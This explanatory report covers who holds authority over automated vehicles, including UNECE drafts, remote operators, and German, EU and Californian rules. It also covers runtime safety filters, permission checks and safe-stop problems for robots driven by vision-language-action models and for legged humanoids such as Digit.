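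Another criterion is where the person is looking. UNECE (2026) lists a proposal from several countries and a European road safety group to explain which areas count. These include the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and in some situations looking at just one of them could be enough. A glance at the instruments would be weak evidence that somebody has noticed a lorry braking ahead, so the criterion's usefulness depends largely on which situations manufacturers and regulators accept.

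The rules also affect who may move a car after a crash. In the draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation reviewed, the car had to stay in place until a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directed it to move. The Alliance objects that in many parts of the US no such person will arrive quickly. The objection is fair for an isolated road at night, but letting the company's remote staff give permission would also address it.

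Police may also need to direct a car that hasn't crashed. According to UNECE, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which a car with a fallback user could hand control to that person in response to an officer's instructions. Manufacturers could also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive.

An officer doesn't have that option in a car without a steering wheel. UN News reports that the forum amended about 90 other regulations so that they also work for vehicles without traditional driver controls. One proposed change, shown in UNECE's *UN R79* (2025), would allow countries to approve such vehicles under the steering regulation.

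The new rules leave more for manufacturers to justify than Regulation 157 does. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's representative explaining that they rely less on strict tests with pass marks and more on a "safety case", the manufacturer's argument and evidence that the system is safe. This suits systems that differ widely, but makes claims that a handover allows enough time harder to check. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, therefore wants somebody independent to examine the safety case. The Alliance replies that US regulators have neither the legal power nor the capacity to approve one before a car goes on sale.

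In May 2026, according to UNECE, the working group that drafted the rules listed deactivation among the provisions to amend or improve, so some questions of authority are still open.

### Nineteen mentions of "remote"

The working group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions of the rules don't address. WMG (2026), a research department at the University of Warwick, found 19 references to remote activities in the draft UN Regulation, which defined only one of the terms, remote termination. WMG asked the drafters to define the others and to distinguish remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention, as UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes.

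The missing definitions matter because these activities carry different authority. Someone who monitors a car may have no way to affect it, while Tesla's operators can steer. If a manufacturer's safety case relies on "remote intervention", an approval authority needs to know whether this means responding to the car's requests for guidance or driving it. That determines how much connection delay is acceptable and what happens if the link fails.

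A guidance document could explain the terms, but it can't add new obligations. It is also unfinished, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### Approving a manoeuvre without driving

Germany's Road Traffic Act already defines a remote person's job more exactly. Since 2021 it has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, each with a "technical supervisor" who doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop in a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.

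The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. Both the supervisor and the passengers can deactivate the vehicle at any time, but the software controls how it stops and brings it to a minimal risk condition. Germany treats remote driving separately and has permitted it under a trial ordinance since December 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divides authority in much the same way. It sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles for uses such as passenger transport in a predefined area. A "remote intervention operator" may, if it is safe:

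- activate, restart or deactivate the ADS
- ask it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre
- confirm a manoeuvre that it has proposed while stationary
- change the route or stopping points
- after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h

The operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, and the ADS keeps performing the whole driving task. Tesla's remote driving would not fit this description.

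Requiring the car to be stationary gives the operator time to look, but neither this rule nor the German check protects against a wrong answer like the one about the school bus in Austin.

The European Commission lets automated vehicles that people can also drive switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so nobody has to wake up, understand the traffic and start steering within ten seconds. But somebody in the driver's seat who sees the car heading for a hole in the road can't take over while it is moving.

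*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Tests must show that a person outside the car can override or deactivate the system. In another test, a person inside uses the car's controls, and the car must then continue "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer", so the manufacturer has some say in how the car responds to that person.

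### California: a person to talk to

California's rules deal more with how to reach a human than with what that human can do to the car. Since July 2026, a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, has required companies running cars with nobody at the wheel to keep a dedicated telephone line open for emergency services. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that an officer beside it can talk to a remote human operator. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

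This gives emergency services some authority over a whole fleet, which would be useful in a blackout like San Francisco's. But the two-minute limit applies only to the company directing its cars to leave, and a car that is already stuck may take much longer to clear the street.

The state's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a remote operator who held the right class of driving licence, monitored the car and could talk to its passengers. The rules allowed the operator to drive the car or bring it to a minimal risk condition, but didn't require the ability to do either. A company could therefore meet the definition with an operator who could only warn the passengers if the car was heading into danger. In 2025 the state's motor vehicle department proposed new rules that separate remote drivers from remote assistants, so the 2018 definition may no longer apply.

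### Should a person have the last word?

The idea that a person must have final authority is long established in traffic law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which the United States never joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. A 2016 amendment accepted automated functions if they met UN vehicle regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off. A 2022 amendment let an automated driving system (ADS) satisfy the driver requirement if it complies with national law.

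The best reason for the old rule, as for soft limits in airliners, is that the designers may have overlooked something, such as a police officer waving from a bridge. This is a good reason to let an attentive driver in the driving seat of a Regulation 157 car override it, but it applies less well to someone who is untrained, isn't watching the road or is sitting in the back.

US regulators have used the opposite argument for cars with no manual controls. The federal brake standard requires a foot pedal, and NHTSA has proposed to change this for such cars. According to *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, passengers could press a pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated driving system. For example, a child who pressed the pedal could stop the car in fast motorway traffic.

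That is a convincing argument against the pedal, but not against letting passengers stop the car. The German rule avoids the danger by letting a passenger deactivate the software but leaving the software to choose where and how to stop. A passenger who smells smoke can therefore end the trip without judging the traffic behind.

Some American proposals go further and treat the software itself as the driver. A January discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) includes a bracketed clause that would do so whenever the automated driving system (ADS) is engaged. Consumer Reports also wants regulators to judge the system as a driver. This would stop a company from blaming a passenger who had no controls, but it wouldn't establish who could have prevented a crash. Investigators would also need to know what any remote staff did, and Consumer Reports asks companies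 to report whether they were using remote assistance or remote operation when the crash happened.

A remote supervisor also has authority only while the connection lasts. German law requires a vehicle that loses this connection to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This keeps driverless cars from travelling on when nobody can intervene, but if a mobile network failed across a city, every car that depended on it would have to stop at about the same time.

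## Robots run by vision-language-action models: filters, stops and what they miss

A driverless car that loses contact with its supervisor can usually pull over and stop, but stopping is a less dependable fallback for some of the newest robots. A robot in a kitchen or hospital can do harm without hitting anything, and a two-legged one may fall on somebody when it loses power. The planner in such a robot is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements.

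### From an instruction to a movement

A VLA takes in images from one or more cameras, an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl", and measurements of the robot, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that nearly all the leading models build on a network already trained on images and text from the internet. This helps the robot respond to objects and phrases that were not in its own training.

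The model outputs a series of commands for the arm and gripper. Some models pick each command from a fixed set of steps, much as a chatbot picks its next word. Others output continuous values such as velocities, which make the motion smoother but are harder to learn.

Many models produce commands in batches called action chunks. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) used the VLA π0.5, which produced ten commands per chunk at a nominal rate of 20 a second, so the arm moved for half a second on one set of images. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so a monitor that protects people has to check each command against newer sensor data than the model used.

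### Why nobody can verify the commands in advance

To verify a program, engineers need a precise statement of what it must never do. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) explains why verification is hard for robots run by neural networks. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to prove anything about. The camera's pixel values are exact, but nobody can write down which combinations amount to a person or a hot pan. Even with a suitable statement, verifying the whole chain from camera to motor would take an impractical amount of computation.

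Testing doesn't fill the gap, because a kitchen robot that can do 50 things with 200 objects in 20 places has 200,000 possible tasks, not counting changes in lighting or furniture. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) also point out that a VLA receives no map of free space, so an engineer can't check one to see whether the model has missed a glass beside a plate.

Zheng and colleagues recommend dividing the system into parts that exchange meaningful information, such as a list of objects and their positions, because engineers can verify some of those parts separately. They recommend runtime assurance for the rest.

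### The layers around Digit

Digit is a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics. Its protective layers would be much the same whatever software planned its movements. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added them:

- By the third generation, the robot had only a remote emergency stop.
- Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. If communication with it failed, the robot fell over.
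- Later, it put a safety controller on board, which can step in when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop and a handheld unit for the customer's staff.
- Every Digit at a customer's site still works behind physical barriers.

Agility's fifth-generation robot is supposed to work near people without barriers. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, an AI system and several sensors detect people, and the robot can go around them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller triggers these responses if somebody gets too close. Agility plans early access for the first half of 2027.

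Safety monitoring is much harder without barriers. With a barrier, a door switch can establish that nobody is near the robot. On an open floor, the robot has to recognise people, and Agility uses AI for that too. Even a perfectly reliable controller won't stop the robot for a kneeling worker if the detector misses them. Agility rightly wants the standards for AI in safety functions to require measured performance and continued monitoring after a robot enters service. Customers should ask how often the detector misses people.

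The detector runs on a safety platform that NVIDIA adapted from its work on automated vehicles. Amit Goel, the company's senior director of robotics and edge-AI ecosystem, argues in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" must communicate often. More context could prevent needless stops, but each message from the planner to the monitor can also let a planner's mistake affect the monitor, which is why the factory cell keeps the two apart.

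### A supervisor for Amazon's warehouse robots

Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, proposes another set of layers for wheeled robots that share a warehouse with people at up to 2 m/s. Negri, who heads robotics safety at Amazon, used STPA, the hazard analysis that engineers also applied to the X-62A. In most of the dangerous scenarios it produced, no hardware had failed:

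- The vision model fails to recognise staff in yellow vests because its training images didn't include them.
- A passing robot blocks the laser's view for 67 milliseconds, and somebody steps into the blind spot.
- New lighting lowers the model's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, and nobody notices.
- A zone designed for 20 robots holds 50, and the delay in processing rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

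In the last case, a robot at 2 m/s travels an extra 32 cm before it responds.

The proposed supervisor monitors the sensors and the model for such problems. It can slow the robot, stop it or change its mode, whereas the existing safety logic can only stop it or let it continue. The speed limit is 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m. The robot must acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, so that if radio interference blocks a stop command, the failure is detected.

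The supervisor was still in development in March 2026, with a 30-day trial of ten robots to follow. One target is to detect hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow up to 1,000 misses, far too many if the supervisor were a person's only protection. It could reduce the number of dangerous situations, but the robot would still need a simpler sensor that stops it for any object in its path.

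### The control barrier function

Slowing down in fixed steps is crude. A control barrier function lets a safety filter reduce the speed continuously, and only as far as necessary. It starts with a safety measure h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot approaching an obstacle, h can be the gap minus the smallest gap allowed:

h = gap − minimum gap

The filter must keep h from falling below zero. It does so by limiting how fast h may fall:

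rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses the rate constant α. When h is large, the robot may approach quickly. The permitted speed falls as h shrinks, and when h reaches zero the robot may not come any closer.

Suppose the gap is 0.5 m, the minimum is 0.2 m and α is 2 per second. Then h is 0.3 m, and the robot may approach a stationary obstacle at no more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. If the planner requests 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.6 m/s. A request for 0.5 m/s goes through unchanged. The limit falls as the robot gets closer:

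| Gap | h | Fastest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

A robot that always moves at the limit approaches the minimum gap but never reaches it, because h then shrinks as h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting value of h and t is time. In the example, the gap after one second is 0.24 m.

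The filter chooses, from the commands that satisfy the limit, the one closest to the planner's request. If u is the command and u_req the request, it minimises ‖u − u_req‖². In the example, if the request also included 0.3 m/s of sideways motion past the obstacle, the filter would leave that part unchanged. An arm needs a separate limit for each protected part of its body, and a solver finds the closest command that satisfies all of them. A Simplex monitor replaces the planner's whole command with the fallback's, whereas this filter changes the command only as much as the limits require.

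Nav2's approach zone, described earlier, follows nearly the same rule. Keeping the time to collision above 2 seconds means the speed can't exceed half the gap per second. This is a barrier condition with a minimum gap of zero and an α of 0.5 per second.

### Choosing the rate constant, and people who move

A higher α makes the filter intervene later, so the robot has to brake harder. A robot moving at the limit has a speed of αh, so it must decelerate at α times its speed. At 1.0 m/s with an α of 2, the filter first intervenes at a gap of 0.7 m and the robot must slow at 2 m/s². With an α of 10, the filter intervenes only at 0.3 m and the robot must slow at 10 m/s², about as hard as a car in an emergency stop. If the motors can't do that, h falls below zero even though every command was correct.

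A person moving toward the robot also reduces h. If they approach at speed w, the robot's own approach speed can be at most αh − w. In the example, a hand moving at 0.4 m/s lowers the limit from 0.6 to 0.2 m/s. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the limit is −1.0 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 1.0 m/s or faster. If a wall blocks its retreat, no safe command exists, and the engineer has to decide beforehand what the robot does in that case.

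### Two filters tested on the same model

Agarwal and Wilkinson et al. each added such a filter to π0.5 without retraining the model. Both used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects past obstacles. Agarwal also made the obstacles move.

| Test | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
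| Agarwal, simulation with moving obstacles | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 → 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 | Not reported |

The first figure in each pair is without the filter and the second with it. The collision rates aren't directly comparable because Agarwal's simulations count a collision whenever something shifts the obstacle by more than 1 mm, even if the arm doesn't touch it. In those simulations, the share of runs with recorded contact fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On the real arm, a difference as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the runs were independent.

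The two filters protect different things. Agarwal's guards the gripper, wrist and forearm against a single hazard. A language model names the hazard at the start, a detector locates it, and a tracker follows it on camera. In one set of simulations, tracking the hazard instead of relying on its starting position lowered the collision rate from 30.3% to 22.4%. But the tracker can't correct a wrong choice at the start, and in 6 of 624 runs the filter guarded against the wrong object.

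Wilkinson and colleagues instead protect the whole arm against everything the sensors detect. They compute h throughout the workspace by solving Poisson's equation, setting h to zero on every obstacle's surface. The solution is smooth and positive in free space. Computing it at 1 cm resolution for the entire workspace took about 262 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 42 cm. The team therefore used a 3 cm grid overall and a 1 cm grid around the task, which took 8.5 milliseconds.

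The filter also treats an object in the gripper as part of the arm, because an arm that clears a vase can still knock it over with the bottle it is carrying. When the filter ignored the held object, the share of runs that avoided a collision fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

In a test on a real arm, π0.5 had to put a banana in a bowl among obstacles, which its training for this task had not included. A person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The arm avoided them and completed the task twice in one continuous trial. This shows that the filter can run fast enough with real sensors, but a few demonstrations don't establish a collision rate.

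### What the filters cost

Avoiding collisions can help a robot finish its task, since knocking something over may end the attempt. But in one of the four groups of tasks that Wilkinson and colleagues tested, the completion rate fell from 49.5% to 39.0% with the newer filter. With an older filter that protected only the end of the arm, the robot completed more tasks overall (68.1% against 55.5%) but had about three times as many collisions. The share of tasks completed safely was about the same with both, so the newer filter mostly prevented collisions in tasks that the robot would otherwise have completed unsafely, and left those tasks unfinished.

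Agarwal found the same pattern with stationary obstacles. The share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. The model has no part in the filter's corrections and can't respond to them within a chunk. After the filter pushes the arm aside, the arm may keep trying to move through the bottle instead of going around it.

A more serious weakness is that Agarwal's filter carries out the model's original command when it can't find a command that satisfies every limit. This gives the planner full authority when the filter has no safe command to offer. Agarwal acknowledges that the filter lacks a certified fallback. For an arm bolted to a table, stopping would be a better default.

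As with Simplex, the filter's guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions in their simulations partly to obstacles that the cameras never observed and held objects that slipped. The guarantee therefore covers only obstacles that are on the map of the surroundings.

### Safe movements with harmful results

Suppose a hospital robot picks up the wrong box of tablets and hands it to a patient. The arm avoids every obstacle, slows down near the patient's hand and releases the box gently. The safety measure h stays positive throughout. The right and wrong boxes may be the same size and shape, so the filter's distance measurements can't distinguish a correct delivery from a dangerous one. A kitchen robot can also stay within every geometric limit while putting a sealed jar in a microwave, where heating can make the jar burst.

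A geometric filter can sometimes prevent this kind of error if it gets the right target from another source. Most tasks require the robot to touch something, so the filter has to be told which object to exempt. In their hardware tests, Wilkinson and colleagues used a separate detector to find the objects named in the task and removed them from the obstacle map. In simulation, some tasks failed because the model reached for the wrong object and the filter kept the arm away from it.

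A hospital could use this deliberately. If the prescription system supplied the barcode of the right box, the filter could treat every other box as an obstacle. That wouldn't help with the jar, because the robot is supposed to touch both the jar and the microwave.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that finds the target using the VLA's own attention, which indicates the parts of the image that most influence its output. The filter exempts the object that the VLA seems to be aiming for. This removes the need for a second model to find the target, but it also means that the planner determines what the monitor ignores. If the VLA is reaching for the wrong tablets, the filter will exempt those tablets.

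Some safety rules have nothing to do with distance, such as turning off the stove before leaving the kitchen. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a learned filter that accepts rules in ordinary language, including rules about the order of steps. With camera images as input, the robot followed the required order in 80% of runs on one task and 64% on another, but never completed the second task. On two tasks with rules against collisions, it collided in 46% and 72% of runs. Such filters cover more kinds of hazard than geometric filters do, but they are much too unreliable to replace them.

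### Asking permission before acting

Another proposal is to let nothing the model suggests reach the motors until a separate component has authorised it. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, reviews the research and sets out seven checks. For the robot in the hospital, they might look like this:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Is this the medicine that the patient should get? |
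| State | Are the camera images and position estimates reliable enough to act on? |
| Physical feasibility | Can the arm make this movement without a collision or overload? |
| Place and rules | May the robot hand out medicine on this ward? |
| Time | Will the movement still be safe when the arm carries it out? |
| Fallback | What should the robot do if it may not proceed? |
| Record | Could an investigator later reconstruct the decision? |

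The component can authorise the action, modify it, block it, start a fallback or refer it to a person.

Or gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, it needs this much room:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

A pallet hides part of the aisle, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space, but an out-of-date map shows more. A check of the instruction finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and a speed controller that uses the map also accepts the command. Because the software keeps running with no sign of a fault, Or calls the result a "silent failure". The state check, the most valuable of the seven, is meant to prevent this. MCAS also acted on a reading that nothing had checked for plausibility.

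The scheme comes from Or, who heads a company and reports no test of it. Applying it to every movement would interrupt safe work and slow the robot. Suppose each of the seven checks wrongly refuses one safe chunk in 1,000, independently of the others. At two chunks a second, a one-minute task involves 120 chunks and has about a 57% chance of at least one needless refusal. The check of meaning is also slow. In Agarwal's system, the language model took 1.1 seconds just to name the hazard, while a new command was due every 0.05 seconds.

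It makes more sense to require permission for actions that are hard to undo. The hospital robot could pick up a box freely but need permission before letting the patient take it, and the kitchen robot could need permission before switching on the microwave. A one-second delay hardly matters at those points, and the robot can wait safely with the box in its gripper. The geometric filter would still check each command between those points.

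Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a related design in 1,000 simulated trials. Their layer checks a robot's actions against written policies, monitors each action as it runs, and can undo it or call a person. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Other methods that checked actions beforehand did equally well, but they detected none of the violations that arose after an action had begun, while the new layer detected 61.3%. When conditions drifted during a task, the robot still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer.

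Approving an action beforehand therefore isn't enough, because the situation may change while the robot carries it out. The results also depend on someone having written the right policy. A layer with no rule about sealed containers would let the robot heat the jar.

### Models that judge hazards themselves

Nobody can write a rule for every dangerous combination of objects, so designers might ask a model with general knowledge whether an action is safe. Such a model may well recognise that a sealed jar can burst, but knowing about a hazard doesn't ensure that a robot refuses to create it. In SafeAgentBench, a benchmark cited by Qin and colleagues, even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of hazardous tasks. The models it tested are now old, so current ones may refuse more often.

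A separate judge is better than relying on the planner to avoid harmful actions, as long as the two make different mistakes. If the planner proposes a harmful action in one task out of 1,000 and the judge catches 90% of them, one task in 10,000 ends in harm. But if half of the planner's errors come from smudged labels that both models misread, the judge catches only 90% of the other half, and the rate rises to about one in 1,800. A barcode scanner would help the hospital more than a second model looking at the same picture.

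It is reasonable to let a model veto an action it classifies as dangerous, because a needless refusal usually causes only a delay. But letting the same model overrule a geometric filter when it classifies a movement as harmless would give an unverified component authority over a verified one.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A veto is safe only if the robot can stay where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints slightly to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warned in Mint's article that such a robot "can fall over and crush you".

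Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 joules. If it toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, it would hit the floor in about 1.3 seconds. A real robot would partly fold at the knees, but somebody beside it would still have very little time to get away. The separation distance for a factory arm covers its motion only until it has stopped. Digit could fall after stopping, so an engineer might have to add its reach of up to 2.2 m to the separation distance in every direction.

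The fall caused by the external safety controller showed Agility that treating a lost signal as an order to stop, which is the cautious choice on most machines, created a new hazard on its robot.

Digit now uses a category 1 stop, in which the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard safety controller meets performance level d, the same level as the enabling function in a factory cell.

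But the safety controller can only order the stop. Other software has to keep the robot balanced while it stops, so that software becomes part of the safety function. If a learned model does the balancing, the safety controller's ability to switch it off doesn't justify leaving it unverified. The delay in removing force may also hurt someone whose hand is caught in a joint.

A legged robot can't make a controlled stop if its battery fails or a knee motor breaks. The German company Neura designed its 80 kg humanoid for that case. Its founder told Mint that the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The developer Dexmate avoids the problem by putting the arms on a wheeled base that holds the heavy battery. Operators of warehouses with level floors may have little reason to accept the danger of a legged robot falling.

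Digit 5's ability to sit down is a sensible compromise. If sitting lowers the centre of mass to 0.4 m, a later loss of power releases about 500 joules instead of 1,100. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. It might wait for a person at a distance and sit down for one who comes close. Sitting also takes time, so the robot has to detect the person early enough to finish.

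### The draft standard ISO 25785-1

Existing safety standards leave a gap here. The British standards body BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The number of legs doesn't matter, and robots that balance on wheels are included. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't cover robots in homes, or machines whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. Part 1 deals with the robot itself, and a later Part 2 with installing it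 for a particular job.

According to ISO's public summary, the standard will set requirements for all significant hazards, in intended use and foreseeable misuse, but the summary doesn't specify how a robot must stop. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that a fall after a loss of power is one of the new hazards the standard must address. The committee's hardest decision will be how long a robot may take to reach a stable position before its power goes off. A long limit prevents falls but also leaves a malfunctioning robot powered for longer.

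The project won approval in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, and in September TecnoAndroid reported that the committee was still reviewing it before a vote by ISO's member countries. Franklin gave a target publication date of May 2028, and Mint reports mid-2028.

Agility expects to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, including in the European Union, where the Machinery Regulation will already apply. It will therefore have to show, before a dedicated standard exists, that its robot stops safely. Agility is helping to write that standard. Its experience with falling robots is useful to the committee, but it has an interest in requirements that its own design can meet.
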